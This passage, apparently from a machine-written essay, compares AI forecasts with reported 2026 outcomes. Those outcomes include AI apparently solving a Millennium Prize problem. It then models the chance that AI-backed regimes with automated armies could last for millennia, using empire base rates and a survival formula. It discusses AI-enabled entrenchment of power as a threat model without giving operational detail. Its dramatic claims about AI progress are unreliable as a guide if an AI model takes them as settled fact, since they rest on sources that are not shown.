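| Expert panel | METR's task length at the end of 2026 | 3.4 hours | 3.1 hours by May |
| AI researchers, December 2024 | When AI would solve a famous open maths problem | About 2054 | Apparently in September 2026 |

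The last row is the most striking. Its question was about problems like the Millennium Prize Problems, seven famous math problems for which the Clay Mathematics Institute offers a million dollars each. According to Todd, AI seems to have solved one of them in September 2026 and had solved hundreds of other important open problems by October.

One superforecaster, Dan Mayland, had come closer by combining the two views. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts*, Mayland starts from a low base rate, since mathematicians had solved only one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems, which were about a century old on average. But he also gave a lot of weight to a remark by Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, that his company might be a year and a half from a solution. Mayland put the chance that AI would solve or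 substantially help to solve one by 2030 at 40 percent, twice the panel's median. He gave only 2 percent for 2027, because a problem counts as solved only when the Clay Institute agrees, at least two years after publication. That forecast may still turn out to be right.

Detailed reasoning about causes has had successes too. In August 2021, before ChatGPT existed, Kokotajlo wrote a year-by-year story of AI development up to 2026. Asterisk's *Before he wrote AI 2027, he predicted the world in 2026* (2026) calls its predictions "frighteningly accurate". But people remember this story because it came true, and we would need to score many similar stories to know how often they turn out to be accurate.

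### Why this says little about how long regimes last

The superforecasters' 2.3 percent was a judgement. In the same tournament, the simplest forecasts based on the past, which extended existing trends, beat the individual forecasters. The superforecasters' error therefore doesn't show that the outside view failed on AI or that it will fail on AI-backed regimes. It is often hard, though, to choose which trend to extend. Todd explains that AI progress sped up in 2024, and that many of his early forecasts fell halfway between the old trend and the new one. Those forecasts were too low because the new trend continued.

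AI's abilities are also different from its effects on society. Most forecasters, including Todd, expected no large effect on employment or economic output by now, and there hasn't been one. The newsletter group expected public concern to rise much more than it did. A model can go from failing a maths test to passing it within a year, but voters, armies and governments often take much longer to change.

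We can also test a base rate for political regimes. Dictatorships fell at a rate of 3.8 percent a year from 2001 to 2017. At that rate, about 14 of the 52 in power in 2017 would have fallen by the end of 2025. At least seven did, so the forecast was too high by a factor of two at most, perhaps because most of these regimes were old and well established. For such a regime to have even odds of lasting a thousand years, its yearly risk of falling would have to be about 55 times lower than 3.8 percent. For a million years, it would have to be more than 50,000 times lower.

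The forecasting errors matter for timing. If AI is advancing faster than experts expected, a government could automate its army sooner, and the old base rates might also stop applying sooner. But automating an army earlier doesn't make it more likely that the army would keep a regime in power forever.

AI might eventually make better forecasts than people do. Alexander (2026) reports in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* that specialised AI systems now equal or beat the best humans on ordinary forecasting questions. Nobody knows how quickly this skill declines as questions become less ordinary. Questions about the next thousand years are an extreme case, because no forecaster, human or AI, has ever had feedback on one.

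### Combining the two views

A forecaster doesn't have to choose between the record and the mechanism argument. Let p be the probability that a given regime is of a new, permanent kind, and suppose that otherwise it faces the same risk as past empires. With Ciliberti's mean lifetime of 298 years, its chance of lasting t years is

S(t) = p + (1 − p) × exp(−t/298).

The mechanism argument bears on p, and the record supplies the 298 years. If p is 1 percent, the results are as follows.

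| Years | Chance of lasting, old risk only | Chance of lasting, p = 1% | Chance that a survivor is of the new kind |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 71% | 72% | 1.4% |
| 1,000 | 3.5% | 4.5% | 22% |
| 2,000 | 0.1% | 1.1% | 89% |
| 10,000 | 3 in 10¹⁵ | 1% | Almost 100% |

The base rate still accounts for most of the chance of lasting a thousand years, so raising p from 1 to 10 percent would only triple that chance, to about 13 percent. Nearly all the chance of lasting ten thousand years comes from p, so a tenfold rise in p makes survival that long ten times as likely. More data on empires would hardly change the ten-thousand-year forecast.

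Watching how long the regime lasted wouldn't help much either, at least for a long time. After a century, the chance that it was of the new kind would have risen only from 1 to 1.4 percent, because most ordinary empires last that long too. The chance would take almost 1,400 years to reach 50 percent. People living under the regime might learn more by finding out whether its army needed human soldiers.

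The formula makes the generous assumption that the new kind of regime never falls. If the regime instead had a 1 in 10,000 chance of falling each year, its chance of lasting ten thousand years would be 37 percent, and the overall chance would drop from 1 percent to about 0.4 percent.

The record of past empires can put a limit on the chance of permanence, but only under the strong assumption that each empire had the same chance, p, of being permanent. The chance that none of 168 was permanent would then be (1 − p)¹⁶⁸. This falls below 5 percent when p exceeds about 1.8 percent, so with 95 percent confidence p is no higher than that. A list of empires with end dates can't include a permanent one, so the limit also depends on no past empire having survived to the present. Counting Japan's monarchy as a possible exception would give one candidate among 169 cases and raise the limit to about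 2.8 percent.

The strong assumption is that AI-backed regimes belong to the same population as those 168 empires, which is false if the mechanism argument is right. If AI can create a new kind of regime, the sample contains no examples of it, so the fall of Rome doesn't limit how often such regimes would last. Someone convinced enough by the mechanism argument to set p at 15 percent would give the regime about an 18 percent chance of lasting a thousand years.

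p is therefore open to Kokotajlo's criticism of weights chosen by intuition. Forecasters can at least break p into specific questions, such as whether AI systems stay loyal or whether one power can defeat its rivals, and revise it as evidence on them arrives. But if Yudkowsky is right that reasoning about new causes yields only loose, qualitative conclusions, nobody can yet say whether p is nearer 0.1 percent or 10 percent. The chance of a regime lasting ten thousand years would then be uncertain by the same factor of a hundred.
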